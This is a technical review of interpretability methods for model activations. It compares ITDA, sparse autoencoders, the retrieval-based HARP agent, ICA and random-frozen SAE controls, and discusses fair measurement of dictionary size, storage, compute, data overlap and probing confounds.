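At equal dictionary size, ITDA generally scored between ReLU and TopK SAEs on two Pythia models and well below the available SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. For this comparison, Leask and colleagues built ITDA's dictionaries from residual-stream activations on 128-token pieces of the Pile, a large public text dataset, then cropped the dictionaries to a fixed size.

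Cropping probably puts ITDA at some disadvantage. The procedure stored each atom because the rest of the dictionary could not reconstruct a certain activation, and nothing replaces the atoms that a crop removes. If the crop keeps the earliest atoms, it also favours the text that came first. A researcher could instead raise the threshold until the procedure stops at the right size, which would take several runs of a few minutes each.

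A separate experiment on Pythia-70M comes closer to holding data equal. Leask and colleagues trained both methods on limited numbers of tokens but did not crop ITDA's dictionaries, because they never reached the crop size on so little text. The experiment therefore matches tokens but not width. ITDA may have fewer atoms than the SAE, which would make any lead more impressive but also means that, where it trails at the smallest token counts, the cause could be either the method or the small dictionary.

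Leask and colleagues advise strong caution about their interpretability scores, for several reasons:

- They left out two *SAEBench* tests, on removing spurious correlations and on disrupting specific concepts, because both make assumptions about an SAE's decoder that do not hold for ITDA.
- They kept sparse probing but consider its scores not comparable. ITDA's weights can be negative, since matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest match in either direction, and its atoms all have length one.
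- Automated interpretability scoring applies to ITDA unchanged, but they doubt that it measures interpretability well for any method.

The ITDA paper's introduction calls the method's automated interpretability scores comparable to those of SAEs, but its discussion says that ITDA performs worse than recent SAEs on interpretability tasks and often about as well as ReLU SAEs. The paper does not recommend ITDA for existing uses, such as tracing circuits, on models that already have public SAEs.

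### What "1% of the time" compares

The 1% figure in Leask and colleagues' published abstract is lower than their GPT-2 Small timings support. Those timings came from the same model and comparable hardware, but very little else was equal. The SAEs came from an earlier study and ranged from 768 to 98,304 atoms, so the dictionaries from the two-hour and eight-hour runs differ 128-fold in width.

ITDA takes less time largely because it stops after about a million activations, so a table that lists "1% of the time" and "1% of the data" as separate advantages counts the same saving twice.

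Leask and colleagues timed ITDA up to its best performance and the SAEs up to the end of their training. If ITDA's score is good enough for the user, the relevant figure is how long an SAE takes to reach that score. Training curves usually rise fastest at the start, so an SAE that ends well above ITDA probably passes ITDA's score some time before training ends. The ratio of SAE time to ITDA time would therefore be smaller at equal quality than over the full runs. On Gemma 2 2B, ITDA never reached the SAEs' scores, and more time would not have closed the gap.

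The reported time for building a dictionary may or may not include running the studied model. For Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Leask and colleagues built the dictionaries on a consumer GPU, but they collected the activations with NNsight and NDIF, tools that give researchers access to the internals of large models. Processing a million tokens up to layer 40 of the 70B model's 80 layers takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, while building a dictionary of 17,939 atoms with $k$ = 40 takes at most 1.2 × 10¹⁶. So at least about 85% of the arithmetic was done before the consumer GPU was used.

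The same expense stopped them from running *SAEBench* on the two Llama models. They offer a case study instead, with three atoms they describe as cherry-picked. One responds to the word "How", another to expressions of surprise, and the third to offers of help with homework. These examples make it plausible that ITDA finds readable atoms in a very large model, but they don't show what share of the 17,939 atoms are readable.

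### ITDA on an image generator

*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko et al., 2025) compares ITDA with TopK SAEs on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. ITDA generally reconstructed activations better at similar dictionary sizes.

Several differences in set-up could have contributed. The SAEs trained on 30 million tokens, far fewer than those in the language-model comparison, so they may have had room to improve. FLUX.1's activations vary mostly along a few dozen directions, and without special treatment more than 99% of the SAE atoms died. Shabalin and colleagues therefore rescaled the SAEs' inputs so that every principal direction had the same variance, which brought dead atoms below 30%. With 30% of its atoms dead, a 64,000-atom SAE has only 44,800 live atoms. Shabalin and colleagues also normalised ITDA's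 inputs, but without the rotation to principal directions, so the two methods did not minimise the same error. This difference may not matter much, because SAEs trained without the rotation performed similarly in other experiments.

They also tried three changes to ITDA: limiting how many atoms it could add early on, storing only the unexplained remainder of each activation instead of the whole activation, and clustering similar atoms afterwards to merge them. None of these significantly improved the trade-off between dictionary size and accuracy. The plain procedure seems hard to improve with small adjustments, at least on this model.

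To measure interpretability, Shabalin and colleagues had a vision-capable language model describe what the most strongly activating images for each atom had in common, then judge whether single images fitted the description. With 64,000 atoms and $k$ = 64, ITDA and the SAE scored about the same. When the researchers looked through the atoms by hand, they found that ITDA's mostly stood for general attributes such as colours, textures and regions of the image, while the SAE's more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. The scores did not capture this difference, which would matter to a user who wants to edit specific objects.

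### HARP: keeping every activation

ITDA discards about 98% of what it examines, whereas HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), the method in *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026), discards nothing. HARP consists of a database of activations, paired with the text that produced them, and a language model agent that searches it. Balasubramanian and Feizi regard an SAE as a lossy database that compresses its training activations into a dictionary, and they ask whether it offers any insight that the uncompressed activations would not.

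They ran about 3,900 documents from the Pile through Gemma 2 9B and saved the activation for every token at one layer, 26 million in all. The agent, GPT-4o-mini, receives an activation without the text behind it. To find out what the activation represents, it works through a loop:

1. It retrieves the stored activations most similar to the target, along with their text, and looks for a shared theme.
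2. It averages the retrieved activations that fit the theme, sometimes subtracting the average of others that do not, to get a direction.
3. It removes that direction from the target and searches again with what remains. If the theme still comes back, it tries different examples or replaces the single direction with several.
4. Once the theme has gone, it looks for the next one.

This closely resembles orthogonal matching pursuit, since each round removes all accepted directions from the original target by least squares. But here a language model creates the atoms during the process, guided by the text, and the aim is to name themes rather than minimise error.

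Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an activation oracle and with the largest public SAE for the model, which has about 131,000 atoms. The oracle is a language model that others had fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. In the results below, AUC is the probability that a method scores a random example of a concept above a random non-example, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | SAE | HARP's use of the database |
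|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a secret word that a model was fine-tuned to hint at | 73% | 80% | 51% | One search |
| Guess the user's gender, as assumed by a fine-tuned model | 94% | 91% | 72% | None |
| Detect a named concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 | None |
| Detect it among closely related texts (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 | None |

Another task was to find the five main concepts in the average activation of a passage. HARP beat both rivals on two datasets, one of short Wikipedia paragraphs and one of summaries of US bills. For this task, the agent searches the database repeatedly.

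The last column of the table matters for judging whether storing activations helps. For gender and for named concepts, the agent doesn't use the database. It writes 25 pairs of contrasting sentences, runs them through the model and takes the difference between the average activations. These are good results for an old technique that needs very little compute, but they don't show that keeping 26 million activations helps. The evidence for that comes from the secret-word task, where the oracle did better than HARP, and from the search for main concepts.

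In the main-concepts task, the original database had so little legal text that it contained nothing close to the subjects of the bills. Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of legal documents, none of them from the test, to recover strong performance. They rightly present this as an advantage of a method that needs no retraining. However, HARP then had data chosen for the test domain while its rivals did not, so the result on the bills is better evidence of flexibility than of performance with equal data.

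The SAE's readout was much simpler than the HARP agent's. Software ranked the active atoms by how strong and how unusual they were, looked up existing descriptions for the top ones, and passed the list to a small language model for an answer. HARP's agent had up to 25 rounds for the same question. Part of the gap may come from this extra work at query time. A closer comparison would give the SAE an agent that could also subtract, search again and revise.

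Balasubramanian and Feizi acknowledge that each HARP query takes more compute than one pass through an SAE or oracle, though far less than training either, but they give no figure. Their instructions for concept detection warn against running HARP over a full dataset because it rebuilds its direction on every call, so it suits interpreting a few puzzling activations but would be a poor way to label a billion.

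### Parameters, data or memory

HARP's 26 million vectors could count as parameters, data or memory. They could count as parameters because HARP's output depends on them as directly as an SAE's output depends on its weights. An activation of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so this would give HARP 93 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Gemma itself. They could count as data because nobody fitted them to anything, and adding a document leaves the existing entries unchanged. Statisticians similarly call nearest-neighbour methods non-parametric because what they store grows with the data. The vectors could also count as memory because they sit on an SSD and the software loads only the parts it uses often.

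To test whether a stored item is part of the finished method, we can delete it after set-up and check whether the method still gives the same answers. An SAE doesn't need its training activations to do this, so those are data. ITDA doesn't need the activations it left unstored. HARP does need its database, so a comparison should count the whole database as part of the finished method, whatever it is called. The test separates four things that a single "storage" figure would combine.

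| | ITDA on Llama 3.1 70B | HARP on Gemma 2 9B | SAE on Gemma 2 9B | Where to charge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool: activations examined | 1 million (8.2 billion numbers) | 26 million (93 billion numbers) | About 1 billion (3.6 trillion numbers) | Making the dictionary |
| Atoms and encoder: numbers used to decompose | 17,939 atoms (147 million numbers) | The whole pool (93 billion numbers) | 131,000 atoms and an encoder (940 million numbers) | The finished method |
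| Labels: text attached to atoms | A prompt and token for each atom | A snippet for each activation | A machine-written description for each atom | The finished method, if the task needs the text |
| Index: structure for fast search | None | A graph kept on disk | None | The finished method, together with query time |

ITDA keeps one in every 56 numbers in its pool, the SAE keeps about one in every 3,800, and HARP keeps all of them. At two bytes per number, the kept numbers take up 294 megabytes for ITDA, 1.9 gigabytes for the SAE and 186 gigabytes for HARP. Comparing the pool of one method with the atoms of another would be meaningless. If the whole pool were counted, ITDA would seem to need 8.2 billion numbers and the SAE 3.6 trillion.

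Whether to charge for labels depends on the task. ITDA doesn't use them to decompose or reconstruct activations, but Leask and colleagues also use ITDA to compare different models, and that comparison relies on the labels. They build a dictionary for each model from the same text, then divide the number of prompt-and-token pairs that appear in both dictionaries by the number that appear in either. In one test, they used this measure to match each layer of a GPT-2 model with the corresponding layer of a copy trained from a different random start. It was right 88% of the time for the small version and 89% for the medium one, against 87% and 78% for the best existing method they tried. Once the dictionaries are built, the comparison doesn't need the vectors, so a short list of labels can replace the 294 megabytes.

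ITDA's labels are also less informative than they look. The Llama atom that responds to offers of homework help is labelled "a", after the token that produced it. In one decomposition of a sentence about robot-assisted surgery on a renal artery, the atom with the largest weight comes from a report on dental surgery, which makes sense, but an atom with a smaller weight comes from a text about a LEGO set. An SAE's atoms come with no text, so somebody has to pay a language model to describe each one. A fair account would include that expense for the SAE and the work of checking the free labels for ITDA.

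HARP's agent needs text to work, so the snippets count in full. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the snippet length as 64 tokens on each side in the main description and 64 characters in the appendix. At about four bytes per token, the longer version would take about 13 gigabytes. Most of this is repetition, because neighbouring tokens have nearly identical snippets. Saving the documents once, with a position for each vector, would take about 0.3 gigabytes.

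The index affects speed far more than it affects the answers. An exact search without it would take about 186 billion FLOPs and require reading all 186 gigabytes. The index lets the software follow links between similar vectors and check only a small part of the collection, at some risk of missing the closest match. If the graph kept 64 links per vector at four bytes each, it would add 6.7 gigabytes. A researcher can avoid this extra storage by accepting slow searches, so a report should give the index size and the time per query together.

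### Recomputing atoms, and storing them less precisely

Every ITDA atom is the output of a known model on a known prompt, so the prompts can be stored instead of the atoms. The million activations behind the Llama dictionary came from about 7,800 prompts of 128 tokens each, or roughly 4 megabytes of text. The 17,939 pointers to the chosen tokens add little to that. The atoms take 294 megabytes, about 70 times as much.

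If only the prompts are stored, anyone who wants the dictionary has to run them through the model again, which takes up to 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. That is little extra work for someone who already has Llama 3.1 70B loaded and is about to process a lot of text with it, but a serious obstacle for someone who has a file of activations and no means of running the model. The recomputed atoms may also differ slightly on other hardware, and if a provider withdraws the model, the prompts become useless.

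By the same logic, an SAE could be stored as a random seed, the training text and the code. Nobody reports an SAE's size that way, because recreating it means repeating the whole training run. To be consistent, a paper should count either the vectors or the recipe plus the compute needed to follow it. It should not report the recipe's 4 megabytes while also claiming the quick start of a dictionary that is already on disk. HARP's documents come to about 100 megabytes of text, which makes the method easy to publish, but its user still needs all 186 gigabytes in place before the first search.

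Precision changes the number of bytes but not the number of parameters. Balasubramanian and Feizi store each number in bfloat16, a two-byte format, and found no measurable loss in retrieval quality compared with four bytes. They also ran the model itself in bfloat16, so four-byte storage would have added little real information. For the Gemma 2 2B example with 16,384 atoms, two-byte storage would shrink the dictionary of stored activations from 151 megabytes to 75. Comparing that with the SAE's 302 megabytes at four bytes would give a ratio of four to one, but a factor of two would come from the number format rather than the methods. The SAE's weights may tolerate rounding as well. Both methods should use the same format, or each should use the smallest one that leaves its scores unchanged.

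### Overlap between stored and test text

A dictionary that contains a test activation can reconstruct it perfectly with a single atom, but only because it stored a copy. An SAE can also benefit from having seen the test text, but it has little room for copies because it has to fit a billion activations into 131,000 atoms. The more activations a method stores, the more carefully its users need to check for overlap with the test data.

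Balasubramanian and Feizi verified that none of their indexed documents or added legal texts appeared in the test tasks. They also instruct the agent to watch for several snippets from one document, which can look like a concept when they are only close together on the same page.

The Llama case study separates the text that supplied the atoms from the text used to interpret them less cleanly. To show what each atom responds to, Leask and colleagues list its activating passages from a sample of 10,000 prompts. For the homework atom, the two highest-ranking passages both come from the text that supplied the atom. They are still correct examples of when it responds, but they don't show whether it stands for a general concept. The third passage, about help with studying, comes from elsewhere and is better evidence, while the fourth is about help for businesses. Leask and colleagues avoid this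 problem in their worked decompositions by using prompts from a separate test split.

Even when the pool and the test set share no documents, they can contain identical activations. A language model's activation for a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so two documents that open with the same words produce the same activations until they diverge. For example, the Llama atom for "How" has the same weight, 4.331, on three unrelated questions about programming and trigonometry that all begin "Q: How". With prompts of 128 tokens, shared openings could account for a noticeable share of a test set. A simple precaution is to leave out any test token whose entire preceding text also occurs in the pool, and to apply the same filter when testing the SAE.

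### Activations that SAE training uses and discards

SAE training processes far more activations than it stores. Saving all 500 million activations in the Gemma 2 2B example would take 2.3 terabytes at two bytes per number. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a language model with a trillion parameters. Each activation has 7,168 numbers, so saving all 3 billion would take about 43 terabytes.

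Training doesn't require all of that disk space at once, because software can harvest a batch of activations, use it and overwrite it. Shabalin and colleagues passed activations to the SAE in memory while the image model ran, and at one stage moved them through CPU memory without losing speed. ITDA can work the same way. It processes each activation once and immediately keeps or discards it, so its million-activation pool never has to be saved as a file.

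Saving activations uses disk space to avoid rerunning the model. A laboratory that trains ten SAEs on the same layer can save the activations and run the model once, or stream them and run it up to ten times. A comparison should therefore count peak disk space and the number of harvests together as resources used to make the dictionary, not as part of the finished SAE's size.

Counting HARP's stored activations the way we count the SAE's parameters gives a very different comparison from the published one. If HARP could store only 940 million numbers, as the SAE does, it could keep about 262,000 activations. That is 1% of its database, or about 39 of its 3,900 documents. If the SAE could store as many numbers as HARP's database, it could have 13 million atoms, somewhat fewer than the 16 million in the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. Shrinking the database would be the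 easier experiment because it needs no training, and it would show how much of HARP's lead depends on the database's size. The bills example suggests that coverage may matter more than size, because a small set of legal documents fixed a failure that 26 million general-purpose activations had not prevented.

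## Comparing at equal dictionary size and sparsity

To find out which method produces better atoms, a researcher can give both methods the same number of atoms, $m$, and let both use the same number per activation, $k$. Most of the work lies in keeping everything else equal too:

1. Choose one model and one layer, and set aside test text that no method has used.
2. Choose several combinations of $m$ and $k$, since the ranking of methods can change with width.
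3. Build every dictionary from the same activations, or report how the data differ.
4. Measure how many atoms each method actually uses on the test text.
5. Count the atoms that never fire there.
6. Score every method with the same code, using several random seeds.

Using public SAEs avoids much of the training. Karvonen and colleagues released seven SAE designs at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 atoms) and six sparsities from about 20 to 640, for layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. A full grid like this lets researchers measure the effects of width and sparsity separately. *Beyond SAEs* compares methods at three settings: four times as many atoms as dimensions with a sparsity of about 32, eight times with 64, and sixteen times with 128. Each setting allows a fair comparison between methods, but width and sparsity double together, so a change in results from one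 setting to the next could come from either.

It also helps to compare methods that differ in only one way. Mendoza-Smith's expander SAE restricts each atom's coordinates and uses one matrix for both encoder and decoder. Mendoza-Smith's paper therefore adds a dense SAE that also shares its matrix, at the same $m$ and $k$. Any difference between the two SAEs comes from the restriction on coordinates.

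### Atoms that never fire

Two dictionaries of equal size may have different numbers of working atoms. Korznikov and colleagues call an atom dead if it fires on fewer than one activation in a million. By that test, 0.1% of atoms were dead in their fully trained SAEs and at most 1% in the random controls described below. In a dictionary of 73,728 atoms, that is about 70 dead atoms versus at most about 740, too few to affect a comparison.

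The number of dead atoms counted depends on the sample size. An atom that fires once per million activations on average has a 37% chance of never firing in a test of one million. The count also depends on how "dead" is defined. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) studies SAEs for the vectors that models produce from satellite images. It counts an atom as live only if the atom separates at least one land-cover class at least slightly better than chance, so an atom that fires constantly could still fail the test.

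Even live atoms contribute very unequally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 SAEs and found that the ten most frequently firing atoms supplied a median of 7.8% of the total weight on an activation, in dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 atoms. They also gave a language model a description of an atom and asked it to rank three passages by how active the atom would be. The model got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of atoms with the largest share of the weight, and 64.1% for the rest. A plain average over atoms treats an atom that barely contributes the same as one that contributes to almost every activation. Reporting scores separately for heavily and lightly used atoms avoids this.

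### Signed and dense codes

An SAE's coefficients are normally zero or positive, while matching pursuit and ICA also produce negative ones. A signed atom can therefore replace two SAE atoms that point in opposite directions. Allowing either sign adds one bit for each atom used, or 40 bits at $k$ = 40, which is almost exactly what doubling the dictionary adds. A researcher can either count each signed atom as two or restrict the search to positive coefficients.

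PCA and ICA raise a harder problem because they give nearly every direction a nonzero score, so they have no natural $k$. Researchers have imposed one in several ways:

- Cunningham and colleagues kept the $k$ largest scores for each activation, so different activations could use different directions.
- Benson and colleagues allowed PCA, ICA and a related method only $k$ directions in total, the same ones for every input.
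- *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE atoms to check predictions about clinical trials, kept 24 features per token for the SAE and 2 for the model's own neurons, so that each kept about the same fraction of its features.
- *ICA Lens* leaves the scores dense and limits only how many features a classifier may read.

Whether PCA keeps the same directions for every activation or the largest scores for each one can have a large effect on reconstruction. One of the two sets of satellite vectors has 64 numbers per pixel. For an SAE with 1,024 atoms and $k$ = 16, it takes about 116 bits to specify which atoms are used for each pixel. For PCA, it would take 49 bits if the 16 best directions were chosen separately for each pixel, but it takes none when every pixel uses the same 16. Part of the SAE's lead over PCA in that study therefore comes from using the same directions for every pixel. Keeping the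 largest scores for each activation is closer to what an SAE does, and should be the default when the score measures reconstruction.

### Replacing learned parts with random ones

The closest matched control so far comes from Korznikov and colleagues. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions in which random values replace part of what training would learn. In the main experiment, every SAE had 73,728 atoms, read layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and trained on 500 million tokens, with identical hyperparameters and order of data. They used three kinds of control:

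- With a **frozen decoder**, the atoms stay at random directions and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the directions that determine when each atom fires stay random, while the thresholds and the atoms learn.
- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, the atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones.

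The random directions come either from a uniform distribution or from one with the same covariance as real activations. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest weights across a whole batch so that each input has $k$ nonzero weights on average. $k$ is 160, and each score is the mean over three seeds. A dagger marks a score significantly below the fully trained SAE's (p < 0.05). The published table has no significance marks for probing with five atoms.

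| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430† | 0.669† | 0.768 | 0.562† |
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.570† | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554† |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785† | 0.659† | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475† | 0.638† | 0.731 | 0.641† |
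| Frozen encoder, covariance | 0.112† | 0.609† | 0.682 | 0.400† |

Causal editing tests whether atoms can change one fact without disturbing others. The experimenter copies some of the atoms' weights from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

No control matches the fully trained SAE on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the controls match fully trained SAEs, which is too generous because they take the best control on each measure, and no single control is best on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest on one-atom probing but falls far behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing but has one of the lowest scores on five-atom probing.

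Five-atom probing also separates the methods better than the missing significance marks suggest. Applying the paper's one-sided Welch test to its published means and standard deviations gives p ≈ 0.03 for the best control, and the other four controls are further behind.

The raw accuracies make the gaps look small because guessing already scores 0.5. *The Signs Were Always There* reports the share of a trained SAE's above-chance accuracy that a method retains. Its dictionary, taken from the model's own output weights, retains 92–100% in one set of probing tests. By the same measure, the covariance-matched frozen decoder retains 87% of the trained SAE's one-atom score, and the uniform frozen encoder retains 62%.

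The full study makes 30 comparisons, testing two SAE designs against five controls each at three sites, two in Gemma 2 2B and one in Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on one-atom probing and in 20 on causal editing. At least one of these wins is uninformative, because a frozen-decoder SAE on Llama collapsed: it explained none of the variance and scored exactly 50% on probing. Three seeds are also too few to establish that two methods are equal, so the 2.9-point gap in one-atom probing between the trained SAE and the best control could be real and still not reach significance.

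The soft-frozen SAE scored almost as well as the trained one on automated interpretability, averaging 0.88 against 0.90 on 200 randomly chosen atoms from a single run of each. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that training had to move an SAE's atoms far from random directions. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its atoms scoring above 0.7.

### What the frozen parts can and cannot isolate

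All these controls involve a lot of training. A frozen-decoder SAE, for example, still learns an encoder matrix with 170 million weights, so the comparison isolates the value of learning the atoms rather than the value of training as a whole.

This matters most for probing, which uses only the weights that the encoder produces. The frozen decoder's result of 0.692 comes from an encoder trained on 500 million tokens. It shows that a useful encoder can develop around random atoms, but it is little evidence of how well random directions detect concepts. The frozen encoder is a better control for that question, and it does significantly worse. Causal editing depends on both parts, since the encoder produces the weights and the decoder writes the change back into the model.

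The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction learned during training, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the atoms have practically no chance of getting close to an arbitrary true feature, which is correct if "close" means a similarity of 0.8 or more, but does not rule out substantial partial alignment.

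Korznikov and colleagues' tests of tighter limits suggest that this small freedom improves reconstruction considerably. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 leaves room for a learned component of only 0.31, yet explained variance rises from 0.430 with fully frozen atoms to 0.691, which is 62% of the improvement from unrestricted training. They interpret this as evidence that SAEs learn "lazily", making small adjustments to random directions. It could equally mean that small adjustments capture much of the useful structure.

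A control with no training would be more informative. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes an untrained SAE with 131,072 random encoder directions, $k$ = 50 and a decoder that reuses the same directions. Changing its atoms had effects on the model's output that were hard to explain, even in late layers, where the trained SAE's atoms had more explainable effects. For comparison with training-free methods, the most useful control would keep the random atoms but use matching pursuit instead of a trained encoder, at the same $m$ and $k$.

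Benson and colleagues also found, on satellite data, that the comparison depends on the measure. An SAE with a frozen random decoder produced atoms about as specific to single land-cover concepts as a trained SAE's, so the specificity came from sparsity. But on one of the two datasets, the frozen-decoder SAEs left eight times as much variance unexplained as the trained ones. On Gemma, the covariance-matched frozen decoder left about three times as much. The specificity result should be read with caution, because most of the trained atoms matched no concept group, and such atoms also count as not mixing concepts.

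Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right atoms, even when $m$ and $k$ match the data. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and trained SAEs on them with 3,200 atoms and $k$ = 20. When all the directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the other three designs found 7–9%, though all four explained 71% of the variance.

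### Why width alone can raise probing scores

Sparse probing picks the best few atoms from the whole dictionary, so a larger dictionary offers more chances of a lucky match. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this could inflate scores for dictionaries with tens of thousands of atoms.

Suppose that none of the $m$ atoms has any connection with a concept, that the atoms are independent of each other, and that there are $N$ labelled examples. The measured correlation between one atom and the labels is then roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$. The probability that it exceeds $t$ standard deviations is very roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so about $m e^{-t^2/2}$ atoms will do so. The best atom lies near the point where that number falls to one:

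$$m e^{-t^2/2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{2 \ln m} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\text{best}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{N}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, this gives a correlation of about 0.12 for 2,304 atoms and 0.15 for 73,728. Real atoms are often correlated, so they behave like fewer independent atoms, and the true values should be somewhat lower.

Multiplying the width by 32 therefore adds very little. If the two classes are equally common and an atom's weights are roughly normal within each, a correlation of 0.12 lets a classifier label about 55% of those examples correctly, and 0.15 about 56%. On new examples, an unrelated atom is right only half the time. *SAEBench* chooses atoms on training examples and scores them on others, so chance correlations in the training examples cannot explain the frozen encoder's 0.638.

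If a concept corresponds to a direction in a space of $n$ dimensions, some random atoms will also happen to point slightly towards it. By the same reasoning, the best cosine similarity among $m$ atoms is about $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that is 0.08 for 2,304 atoms and 0.10 for 73,728. Because this alignment is real, it also helps on new examples, and it may be enough to detect the concept if activations differ strongly along that direction. It is one plausible reason why random encoder directions score well above chance, but it too grows slowly with width.

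Evidence from trained SAEs suggests that width matters little for probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares all the available SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and finds a very slight trend in favour of smaller dictionaries, while using more atoms per activation seems to help. Any gain that wider SAEs get from luck must therefore be too small to show or be cancelled by some other effect of width. Cancellation is possible because a wide SAE may split one concept among several atoms, and a classifier that uses only one of them would miss part of the concept.

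### Controls for choosing from a longer list

Choosing atoms on one set of examples and testing on another removes the first kind of luck, provided that every choice uses only the training data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, tunes a setting of its classifiers by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and checking on the rest, several times over. It repeats the choice of atoms within each round, because choosing them once from all the training data would let the examples used for checking influence the choice.

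The same paper compares the selected atoms with atoms chosen at random from those that fire, averaging over five draws. This shows how much of a score comes from picking good atoms and how much from reading any 20 atoms.

A different control equalises the number of features after selection. When *SAE-Audit* predicts the sample size of clinical trials, its classifier uses 107 SAE atoms but 408 random directions. The paper therefore also reports results for only the 107 random directions with the largest weights, although these are still picked from a longer list.

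A researcher can equalise the number of candidate atoms by drawing random subsets of the larger dictionary. To compare an SAE with a 2,304-atom method, they would draw 2,304 of the SAE's 73,728 atoms, choose and test the best few, and average the results over many draws. This is simple but puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because the discarded atoms may have covered concepts that nothing in the subset covers, much as cropping leaves gaps in an ITDA dictionary. A win for the SAE is therefore convincing, but if it loses, a small SAE trained at that size might still have won.

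Shuffling the labels checks the estimate above. The researcher assigns the concept labels to texts at random, repeats the whole selection, and records the best correlation. Doing this many times for each dictionary shows how high the best correlation gets by chance at that width, without assuming that the atoms are independent. If test accuracy stays above 50% with shuffled labels, information is leaking from the test set into the selection.

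Automated interpretability scoring usually avoids this problem by averaging over a random sample of atoms, so a larger dictionary has no extra chance of a high score. Cunningham and colleagues found similar interpretability across dictionary sizes, including dictionaries with fewer atoms than dimensions. But a wide dictionary gets no credit in such an average for covering more concepts.

### ICA and methods that cannot reach the SAE's width

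*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han) argues that ICA's small set of directions, at most 2,304 on Gemma 2 2B, contains much of what people look for in an SAE. Liu and Han expect a meaningful direction to be selective, with scores near zero on most tokens and large scores on a few. A random direction mixes many unrelated influences, so its scores look more like a normal distribution. ICA searches for the directions whose scores are least normally distributed.

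They fitted ICA separately to each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using one million activations per layer:

1. They rescaled every activation to length one, so that a few very long ones could not dominate.
2. They subtracted the average and rescaled the space so that all directions had equal variance.
3. They rotated the axes repeatedly until the scores along them were as far from normal as possible.
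4. They accepted the result if all the directions had settled, or if at least 95% had. Otherwise they tried again with half as many directions.

On GPT-2 Small, the first and last steps raised the number of layers with an acceptable fit from 2 to 10 out of 12. Poor results for ICA in older comparisons may therefore come from fits that did not converge.

In Liu and Han's sparse probing results, averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA and ITDA. With 1,000 examples, the highest correlation expected by chance on Gemma would be about 0.13 for ICA's 4,608 one-sided features (two per direction) and 0.14 for an SAE with 16,384 atoms. Having more features to choose from therefore gave the SAE almost no advantage, and ICA's good result doesn't depend on correcting for width.

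The comparison with cut-down Matryoshka SAEs comes closest to equal width, since these SAEs are trained to work at smaller sizes. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the two smaller versions scored below ICA. This is evidence that ICA's compactness doesn't fully explain its performance, but it comes from one layer and one SAE design. The 4,000-atom SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues released for the same layer would be a good further test, because they are close in size to ICA's 4,608 one-sided features and come in several designs and sparsities.

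The methods also differ in training data. Liu and Han report that Google's public Gemma SAEs each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, thousands of times as much data as ICA used, which makes ICA's result more impressive. But the test may suit ICA's dense scores, because it averages each feature over a whole text before training the classifier. Liu and Han observed that SAE atoms tend to fire on single tokens while ICA scores vary more smoothly over related words, and averaging would dilute a brief response more than a sustained one. They could check this by also testing the maximum score in each text.

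Their second test removes features instead of reading them. The experimenter trains one classifier per class, removes the $N$ features most associated with one class, and checks whether that class's classifier suffers more than the others. The ranking changes with $N$:

| Features removed | Result | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few to a moderate number | ICA does better than public SAEs on all three models | A few ICA directions carry much of the information about a class |
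| Many | SAEs catch up and sometimes overtake | ICA loses a large share of its directions, which also harms other classes |

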